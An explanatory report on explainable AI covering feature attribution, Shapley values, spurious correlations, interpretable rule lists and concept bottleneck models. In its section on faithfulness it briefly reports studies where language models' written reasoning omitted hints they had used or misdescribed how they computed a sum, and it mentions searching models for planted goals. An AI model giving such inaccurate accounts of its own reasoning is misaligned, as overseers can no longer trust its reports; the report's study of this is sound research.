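# What explainability does beyond transparency: finding spurious correlations, misaligned objectives and discrimination

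## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainable AI is a field of research that studies how to find out why an AI system produces its outputs and how to present the answer in a form people can use. The field exists because the most capable systems are trained on data, so they have no written rules to look up. A bank that scores loan applications with such a system can see which applicants the system turned down, but finding out why takes separate work. Many researchers call the subject interpretability, though some reserve that word for something narrower. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the two words as synonyms. This report uses "explainability" for both.

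### How training produces a model that is hard to read

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) starts with a very small model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each input by a number, called a parameter or weight, and adds the results. Learning means finding good values for these weights. To do this, developers need data, here the ages, schooling and actual salaries of a group of people, and an objective, a formula that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Large language models are first trained in much the same way, except that the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next in it.

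Developers test a trained model on a test set, examples that they kept out of training. Usually they split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, as Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The usual scores depend only on the model's predictions and the correct answers, so two models that give the same answers get the same score, even if they reach those answers in different ways.

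Anyone can read the finished salary model because each weight belongs to one input. If the weight on age is larger than the weight on schooling, a year of age moves the prediction more than a year of schooling does. A deep neural network can't be read this way because it passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, each working on the results of the layer before, and a single weight may play a part in thousands of unrelated outputs. ResNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, has about 50 million parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetic operations to process one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). That is small by current standards. Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source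 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

Rudner and Toner think the common term "black box" doesn't quite fit such networks, because engineers can inspect every number inside them and understand the mathematics. But they lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to the things they care about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

### Disclosure without explanation

Transparency and explanation are therefore different. Transparency is the disclosure of a system's existence, data, design or reasoning, regardless of how that information is used. An explanation is information about why a system produced an output, or behaves as it does, in a form a person can use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between transparency, which covers "what happened", and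 explainability and interpretability, which cover "how" and "why".

The social network X illustrated this on January 20, 2026, when it published the code that picks posts for its "For You" feed (PPC Land, 2026). An earlier release, in 2023, had contained hand-written scoring rules and their values, under which a reply counted for as much as 27 reposts. In the new version, a language model related to X's Grok estimates how likely each user is to like or share a post, and those estimates determine the ranking. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) pointed out that the company had withheld the trained model, its training data and the weighting of the different reactions. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann added that older versions of the code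 had openly contained a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but any such preference would now be in what the model had learned, where a reader of the code cannot find it.

X held a lot back, but fuller disclosure solves only part of the problem. The release of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six language models, includes the final weights, 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for every step. An outsider can rerun the models, search the data and follow how the weights changed over time, none of which X's release allows. But they still have to work out why a model gave a certain answer. Gilpin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because publishing every parameter and operation gives a perfectly complete account of a network that hardly anybody can understand.

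Explaining a model does not require disclosing it. An auditor can send many invented cases to a secret model, record the outputs and fit a simple, readable model to them. According to the textbook chapter *Explainability*, many outside audits of proprietary models work this way.

Whether an explanation is in "a form a person can use" depends on the person. The same chapter discusses software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and notes that its developer, a fairness auditor, the judge and the defendant would each want a different explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of some target group understand a given thing, in a given context and for a given goal. Few researchers have tested their published methods against that standard. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in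 *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, and found user studies in only 11% of them.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map. If a classifier labels a photograph of a German Shepherd as a dog, the map might highlight the long muzzle, which cats lack. The simplest way to make a saliency map is to cover part of the image, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, work backwards from the output through the network.

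A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. *Explainability* gives the example of a scorecard for predicting rearrest, which assigns points for age and prior arrests. For a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, the scorecard predicts no further arrest. If she had been 23, or had had 11 prior arrests, it would have predicted another arrest.

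Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have instead of raw pixels or words. For example, to find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output, researchers show the network striped and unstriped pictures and look for a direction in its internal activity that separates the two. Then they measure how the output changes when they shift the activity in that direction.

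In that procedure the researchers choose the concept, but they can also start from the network and look for the features it uses internally. A feature here is a pattern of activity that stands for something. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into simpler parts, are a common tool for finding features. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its features acted like a lookup table, with entries for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others carried out addition.

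The last kind of explanation comes from the language model itself, in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer) or in an account it gives afterwards. These explanations need no special tools and read like a person's. But when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup features.

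Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% with feature attribution. But when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them.

Most of these methods explain one decision. Others explain the whole model, for instance by shuffling the values of one input across all cases and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. The two kinds of method can give different results because a complex model may behave very differently for different combinations of inputs, so a summary of its overall behavior can be misleading about a particular person (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*).

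The methods also differ in where the explanation comes from. Post-hoc methods compute an explanation for a finished model that was not designed to give one. LIME, a widely used example, makes small changes to one input, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to the results. A built-in explanation comes from the design of the model or system itself, as with the rearrest scorecard, whose points a judge can add up by hand. But Lipton observes that even a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

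### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The two accounts of 36 + 59 raise the question of what makes an explanation good. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, as when a judge relies on a convincing explanation of a risk score that has little to do with how the model produced the score.

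To show how easily the two get confused, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. So a study in which people perform better with explanations can show that the explanations are useful without showing that they are faithful.

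Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by checking it against the model. If an attribution marks certain words as decisive, erasing them should change the output, and erasing low-scoring words should not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that such a check must be able to fail. It cites an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned weights with random ones. If a method produces the same picture before and after, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. Built-in explanations need checking too. Researchers long regarded attention, the weighting by which many networks pass information along, as a ready-made explanation, until several studies around 2019 cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying. They also expect no method to pass every test, because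 explanations simplify and so lose information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

A common test of written reasoning is to slip a hint into the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that when Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers who say such tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is. Task difficulty seems to matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and also evidence that models often go on writing long after they have settled on one. Chains of thought therefore provide evidence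 about a model, but the quality of that evidence varies.

People often trust explanations without checking whether they are faithful to the model. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern, warning that explanations do not automatically fix a lack of transparency and can make harm worse.

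### The Shapley value

Feature attributions need a rule for dividing credit, and the best-known one comes from game theory. If two players earn 4 together and nothing alone, whoever joins second seems to add the whole 4, so the division depends on the order. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging what each player adds on joining across every possible order, which gives each player 2 in this example.

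In an explanation the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payout. Other researchers had already used the idea this way when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, now a standard tool. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is what input i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sum runs over every possible S. With three inputs, joining first and joining last each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the two ways of joining second has a weight of 1/6.

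If one knows none of the inputs, the best guess is the model's average output. The Shapley values add up to the difference between that average and the output being explained. They also give equal credit to inputs that contribute equally and none to an input that never changes the output, and when two models are added together, their Shapley values add too. No other way of dividing the credit has all these properties. The drawback is that the number of sets of inputs to evaluate doubles with each new input. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten inputs, and software uses approximations beyond that.

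For a linear model whose inputs are statistically independent, the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight and xᵢ the applicant's value. Each attribution is the weight times the distance from the average. Consider a lender that scores applicants, with every input measured from the average applicant, as 2 × income + 1 × years employed − 3 × missed payments. It approves anyone with a score of 0 or above. One applicant is one unit above average in income, average in years employed and two units above average in missed payments.

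| Input | Weight | Distance from average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Years employed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −3 | +2 | −6 |
| Total score | | | −4 |

The lender refuses the loan because of the missed payments. The 0 for years employed means that this applicant's length of employment is average, not that the model ignores employment.

These attributions depend on the point of comparison. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the more obvious attribution, weight times raw value, implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero. The lender might instead compare the applicant with the average approved applicant. If that group were one unit below the general average in missed payments, the attribution for missed payments would be −9, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

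Aas and colleagues also warn that Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, assumes that inputs are independent and can give very wrong explanations when they are correlated, even for a linear model. Suppose that applicants one unit above average in income are typically half a unit above average in years employed, and that applicants with average years employed typically have average incomes. Someone who knew only this applicant's income would expect a score of 2.5, and learning that years employed is average would lower that to 2. In the opposite order, years employed adds nothing and income adds 2. Averaging the two orders gives income +2.25 and years employed −0.25, and the total is still −4 as long as missed payments are unrelated to both. Years employed now has a negative value, even though longer employment raises the score and this applicant's is average, because people with that income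 have usually worked longer. The first set of numbers describes how the scoring formula used each input, and the second describes how learning each input changes the score an observer would expect.

### Uses of explanation, and three views of them

Explanations have five main uses beyond opening a system to view:

- finding spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answer in the available data but have no stable link to it in the world
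- exposing misaligned objectives, goals that a system in effect pursues and that its makers did not intend
- detecting discrimination between groups of people
- investigating failures and incidents
- contesting decisions, when a person wants to challenge or change an outcome

There are three broad views of how well explanations help people find spurious correlations, misaligned objectives and discrimination. The first is that explanations reveal what training objectives leave out. The second is that explanation must be part of a system's design from the start. The third is that testing and outcome data are better than explanations for finding these problems.

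## The view that explanations catch what training objectives leave out

A training algorithm improves a model only on what its objective measures. People who want a safe, fair or medically sensible system usually want more than that, and on this view explanations let them check for the rest.

### Incomplete goals

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they haven't fully formalised a problem. Developers can write accuracy as a formula, but they can't list every test a semi-autonomous car must pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. If they can see how the system reasons, they can check its reasoning against requirements they couldn't write down.

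Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensors may be rough, but engineers can calculate the likely error and allow for it. When the goal itself leaves something out, nobody knows how large the resulting error is, and measuring performance against that goal won't reveal it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this sort. In scientific research, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define, so researchers ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. In safety work, engineers cannot list all the ways a complex system might fail, let alone test them all. In ethics, a lender may want a fair loan classifier, but their idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Even developers who encode protections for particular groups may miss a bias they did not anticipate. For example, developers unintentionally built gender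 bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and people noticed it only afterwards.

The fourth situation is a mismatched objective, where developers train the system on a measurable proxy for the real goal. A clinical system might aim for the best cholesterol control, for example, without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. The last situation is a trade-off between two goals, such as privacy and accuracy. Developers may be able to define both exactly and still not know how much of one they give up for the other. This case fits the argument less well than the rest, because developers can often measure such a trade-off by building and testing several versions of a system.

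Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs explaining. People can do without an explanation if wrong results have no serious consequences, or if they have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on the stakes. They see little need for explanation in a phone camera or an online translator, but they say relying on an incomprehensible system may not be an option where one wrong decision could endanger a life or lose a lot of money. Collision avoidance is a difficult case for that position because the stakes are very high and the trust comes from a long record of use.

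Lipton similarly argues that people who ask for an explanation must want something that the usual test scores leave out, since those scores ignore how a model reaches its answers. For example, an employer wants hiring software to pick productive staff and to act ethically and legally, but ethics and legality usually cannot be optimised directly.

A mismatch can also appear when people start to use a model. Lipton describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the aggressive treatment that had lowered their risk.

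Lipton suggests that better objectives and performance measures could also reduce some of these mismatches, for instance by counting serious errors more heavily. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that researchers made rapid progress on fairness and privacy without interpretability once they had formal definitions of both. The case for explanation is therefore weaker where people can formally define what they want.

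### Why a test set can miss the problem

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers have not fully written down the real goal, so they train on a proxy objective.
2. Two models can score the same on the proxy objective and differ on the real goal.
3. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, test scores cannot separate the two models.
4. Information about the models' reasons sometimes can.

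Suppose developers test two horse classifiers on 1,000 photos, 500 of which show horses. All the horse photos, and no others, carry a small tag naming the website they came from. One classifier has learned to answer "horse" when it detects the outline of a horse, and the other when it detects the tag. Both classify every photo correctly.

The developers then try 1,000 new untagged photos, 500 of horses and 500 of other things. The tag rule classifies them all as "no horse", which is correct for the 500 photos of other things and wrong for all the photos of horses.

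| Classifier | Score on test photos | Score on new photos | Effect of covering the tag on a horse photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 100% | 100% | None |
| Tag rule | 100% | 50% | "Horse" becomes "no horse" |

The first test was large enough to justify fair confidence that each classifier makes very few mistakes, but only on photos from the same source. A classifier with a true error rate above 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of getting 1,000 photos in a row right. Testing more photos from that source would reduce the remaining uncertainty, but it would not reveal that the tag rule fails on half of the new photos from elsewhere.

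Covering the tag in a single photo is enough to tell the classifiers apart. A saliency map can be made by automatically covering each part of the picture in turn, so nobody has to suspect the tag beforehand. Samek and Müller note that an explanation can, in extreme cases, reveal a fault from a single test image, while ordinary evaluation needs a large test set. They call models like the tag rule "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was picking up cues from its questioner. Their examples include a real competition winner that recognised horses by a copyright watermark.

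Supporters of testing stress that anyone who suspected the tag could check by photographing a few untagged horses. Explanations have their clearest advantage with faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Faithful reasons and people who can judge them

The horse example shows that explanations could help, but in practice they help only if they are faithful to the model and somebody recognises a bad reason when they see one.

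An unfaithful explanation can lead developers to reject a good model. Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small second model trained to read some piece of information from the network's internal activity. A probe might well detect the tag inside the shape-rule classifier, since the tag is in the picture, even though the classifier does not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding that a model uses everything it represents, citing earlier work in which models encoded properties of language that their task did not require. It recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the model's later computations and behaviour change as expected.

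An explanation can also look right for reasons that have little to do with the model. Grundy (*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, 2026) trained a classifier to tell 33 types of tumour apart from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test data. Feature attributions picked out genes that biologists already use as markers of the organ where a tumour began. But attributions from untrained networks and a plain ranking of genes by average activity also showed statistically significant associations with the right tissues.

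Grundy could distinguish the explanations only by intervening on the model. Replacing the ten genes that the trained model's attributions ranked highest for each tumour type cut the classifier's margin by 28.6 points on its internal scale. Replacing the genes ranked highest by an untrained network cut it by 19.9 points, and replacing random genes of similar activity cut it by less than 1. The trained model's attributions were better, but the untrained network's were close enough that a biologist judging by plausibility could easily have accepted either.

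The tag is easy to recognise as a bad reason because everyone knows it is not part of a horse. In the pneumonia case, seeing that asthma is unlikely to protect anyone takes some medical knowledge. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that saliency maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One of Fel's hypotheses is that a map shows where in the picture a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a classifier identified horses by their brown coats, the map would highlight the horse's body, much as it would for the shape rule.

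Lipton adds that people may, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to be reassuring. He compares this with college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership", which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A reader who checks only whether the stated reason is acceptable would approve those decisions.

### Learning from a model

When a classifier turns out to rely on something unexpected, developers usually suspect a fault, but scientists may hope for a discovery. Samek and Müller say that in the sciences, knowing which features a system uses often matters more than the prediction, and that this is why scientists long favoured linear models, whose patterns they could read.

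*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a recent paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examines Pleiades. The company Prima Mente trained this seven-billion-parameter model on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks on DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

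They then tested the idea without the large model. They fitted a simple linear classifier to fragment lengths from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study. It scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients from healthy people. A classifier that used methylation alone scored 0.55. These figures are rough because there were so few people. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so fragment length may not be the better signal.

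Goodfire also acknowledges that its analysis identifies what drives the model's predictions, which could be the disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length might be such an artefact, like the website tag. The result on people from a different study makes that less likely, but Goodfire says only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) regard this as a general limit, because interpretability research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". They cite models that accurately predict planets' paths without having learned Newton's mechanics. Even a faithful explanation of such a model would not give a physicist the law of gravity. Hu and colleagues likewise treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world that needs independent evidence.

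Checking the findings on many more patients can provide more evidence. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using records from more than 41,000 patients. The researchers found 397 concepts with 4,463 statistically significant links to diseases that patients developed one to four years later. In two held-out groups of patients, 69% and 74% of the links appeared again. But only 27% remained after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking and other possible causes, which suggests that many of the concepts were partly signs of general illness.

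One imaging pattern around the liver and bile ducts was linked to 96 of the 141 diseases, and 52 of those links remained after the adjustment. Holland and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern by gallbladder removal, cirrhosis or the other conditions they checked. They suggest that the imaging model may have learned a sign of disease that doctors have not yet recognised.

Scientists can also make discoveries with very little explanation. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic candidate that a deep-learning model picked out with little indication of why it should work. Laboratory tests and experiments on infected mice then provided evidence that it worked, and researchers later used explainable models to identify structural reasons for antibacterial activity. Explanations help most when there are more candidates than anyone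 can test, because they suggest which to test first.

### Judging explanations by the actions they enable

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed judging explanations by whether they help people find errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, develop that idea into a standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its findings inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research.

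They grade work on concreteness, or how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, or how good the evidence is that the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" ranks at the bottom for concreteness. Work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, ranks high on both.

Orgad and colleagues expect interpretability to be most useful in five areas:

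- failures that persist as models grow, such as hallucination
- alignment, which means making sure that a system behaves as intended
- targeted repairs that avoid retraining a whole model
- the design of new models
- the translation of technical findings into terms that experts can use, such as the clinical features behind a diagnosis

Their boldest claim is that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment is about what a model optimises for. This is relevant to experiments in which investigators search a model for a planted goal.

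Orgad and colleagues are less confident about what the field has achieved so far. They say researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another, when they should compare them with ordinary techniques such as changing the prompt or training the model further. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, these ordinary techniques often did better. They also cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance on the tasks the explanations are meant to support, and concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

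David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research has value and do not ask for immediate results from all of it, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings allow people to do.

By their standard, developers who discover that a horse classifier relies on website tags would still have to act on the discovery, perhaps by cropping out the tags and retraining, and then show that the classifier recognises untagged horses. They would also have to compare the result with what they could have achieved without explaining the classifier, by collecting photos from more websites.

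## The view that explanation must be built into the system

Supporters of built-in explanation think that how well people can explain a system depends on its structure, and that a display added at the end can't make up for a structure without readable reasons. Developers who explain a finished horse classifier, for example, have to reconstruct reasons that nobody designed it to show. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) compares explainability with safety, which engineers also have to design into a system from the start.

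*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training improves a network's predictions but does nothing to make its internal activity line up with human concepts. Post-hoc methods may therefore search for a structure that doesn't exist. The paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model when they start from different random numbers.

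In practice, this view asks developers to do four things:

- write down, before training, who will need an explanation, of which decisions and for what purpose
- choose a model or architecture that produces its outputs from the same reasons it reports
- keep records while the system runs, so that people can reconstruct its decisions later
- check the explanations again whenever they retrain or change the system

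### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for built-in explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For decisions such as bail or medical treatment, Rudin wants developers to use models that people can read directly.

Many post-hoc explanations are second, simpler models that imitate the original. Rudin argues that such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision may have no way to know whether the explanation they received is wrong.

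An imitation can mislead even when its predictions closely match the original model's. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Using it as an explanation would mean telling black defendants that the original model predicted their rearrest because of their race, which that model never used. Rudin suggests calling these imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

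This criticism applies to some post-hoc methods more than others. Covering the website tag on a horse photo, for example, tests the classifier itself, so there is no second model whose output could differ from the classifier's.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its formula is secret and needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of these wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to account for the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

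Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
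4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To find the list, CORELS minimised

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that developers are willing to give up to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and that three rules misclassify 34% of cases, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that lowered the errors to 33.5% would bring the total to 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so CORELS would leave it out. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

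The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error, so in this case the courts gained no accuracy from the secret formula and its 130 inputs. The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. A readable model can still be objectionable. The first rule treats young men differently from young women, but at least a defendant can see that and challenge it.

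Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin expects resistance, because companies that charge for each prediction would lose business to a free list of rules. Interpretable models also take more expert time to build.

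Rudin uses "black box" both for secret models and for models too complicated for anyone to understand. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, reply that complexity is a matter of degree and depends on the reader's background knowledge. If they are right, developers can't call a model interpretable without saying who will interpret it.

### Concept bottleneck models

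Rule lists work well when each input already means something, like age or prior offences. An x-ray is a grid of pixels, and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with this by making a neural network pass its information through a layer of human concepts. For knee x-rays, the method works as follows:

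1. Radiologists label each training image with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and with a grade for the severity of arthritis.
2. A neural network learns to predict the ten concepts from the image.
3. A second, smaller model learns to predict the grade from the concepts alone.
4. For a new x-ray, the network predicts the concepts and the second model turns them into a grade.

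In symbols, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the image, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted grade. The image can affect the grade only through ĉ. A radiologist who thinks a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that one value and see the effect on the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

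Reading concepts from a standard network after training was less accurate than building them into the model. On a task with photos of birds, probes trained on a standard network got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the concept bottleneck models.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model against spurious correlations. They cut birds out of their photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training each species always appeared against one kind of background. For the test, they shuffled which backgrounds went with which species. A standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the best concept models 48.2%. Many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was only weakly linked to any one of them. But Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help.

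All this assumes that the value for "bone spur" carries information only about bone spurs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They removed every four and every five from a set of handwritten digits. Then they trained a concept layer with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and used its outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Neither concept applied to any of the remaining digits, so the predictions should have been right about half the time, but they were right 69% of the time.

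The extra information came from the concept layer's probabilities. The layer might give one digit a 1% chance of being a four and another a 3% chance, and these small differences reflect what the digits look like. The second model learned to use them, which researchers call leakage. A doctor could therefore read "bone spur: 0.7" without knowing what else the number contains.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to find a related problem in the built-in explanations of concept bottleneck models. The concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input images.

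One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the models. A model that depends on its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On images from 100 categories, a model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1%, the same as guessing. A "label-free" model, which uses graded scores from software that matches pictures to text, still scored 65%, about the same as with the correct scores. On an easier set with ten categories, 50 corrections to its concepts lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

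Yes-or-no concepts discard information, which can reduce accuracy. With the labels in their proper places, the ordinary yes-or-no model scored 62.0% on the 100 categories and the label-free model 64.8%. Park's design, which scored 65.5%, also uses yes-or-no concepts, but it learns which of them tend to occur together, so that correcting one updates the others. When Park removed 90% of the concept labels, however, the label-free model did better, by 63.4% to 60.9%. Preventing leakage had little effect on accuracy here as long as there were plenty of labels.

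*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts may fail on reptiles. The paper argues that some leakage is necessary, and that if developers train a leaky model to predict well when all its concepts are correct, users can still improve its answers by correcting any concepts it gets wrong.

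That may be good enough for a radiologist who wants accurate help, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for spurious correlations, because the leaked information might be a shortcut like the website tag. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to show that leaky concept models avoid them.

### Explainability as a software requirement

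Software engineers use the term "non-functional requirements" for qualities a system must have, such as speed and security, as distinct from the tasks it must perform. *In Terms of Explainability* counts explainability among these requirements. For the lender in the earlier example, one requirement might be that the loan officer can see which inputs lowered the score for every refusal, as calculated from the scoring formula itself. A developer can test a system against that requirement more easily than against a general promise of transparency.

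In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) propose that developers specify an explanation's source, depth and scope. The source is either the system's own decision process or a later reconstruction. The depth is whether the explanation covers only how the system used its inputs or also how training led it to use them that way. The scope may be a single decision or the system's behaviour in general.

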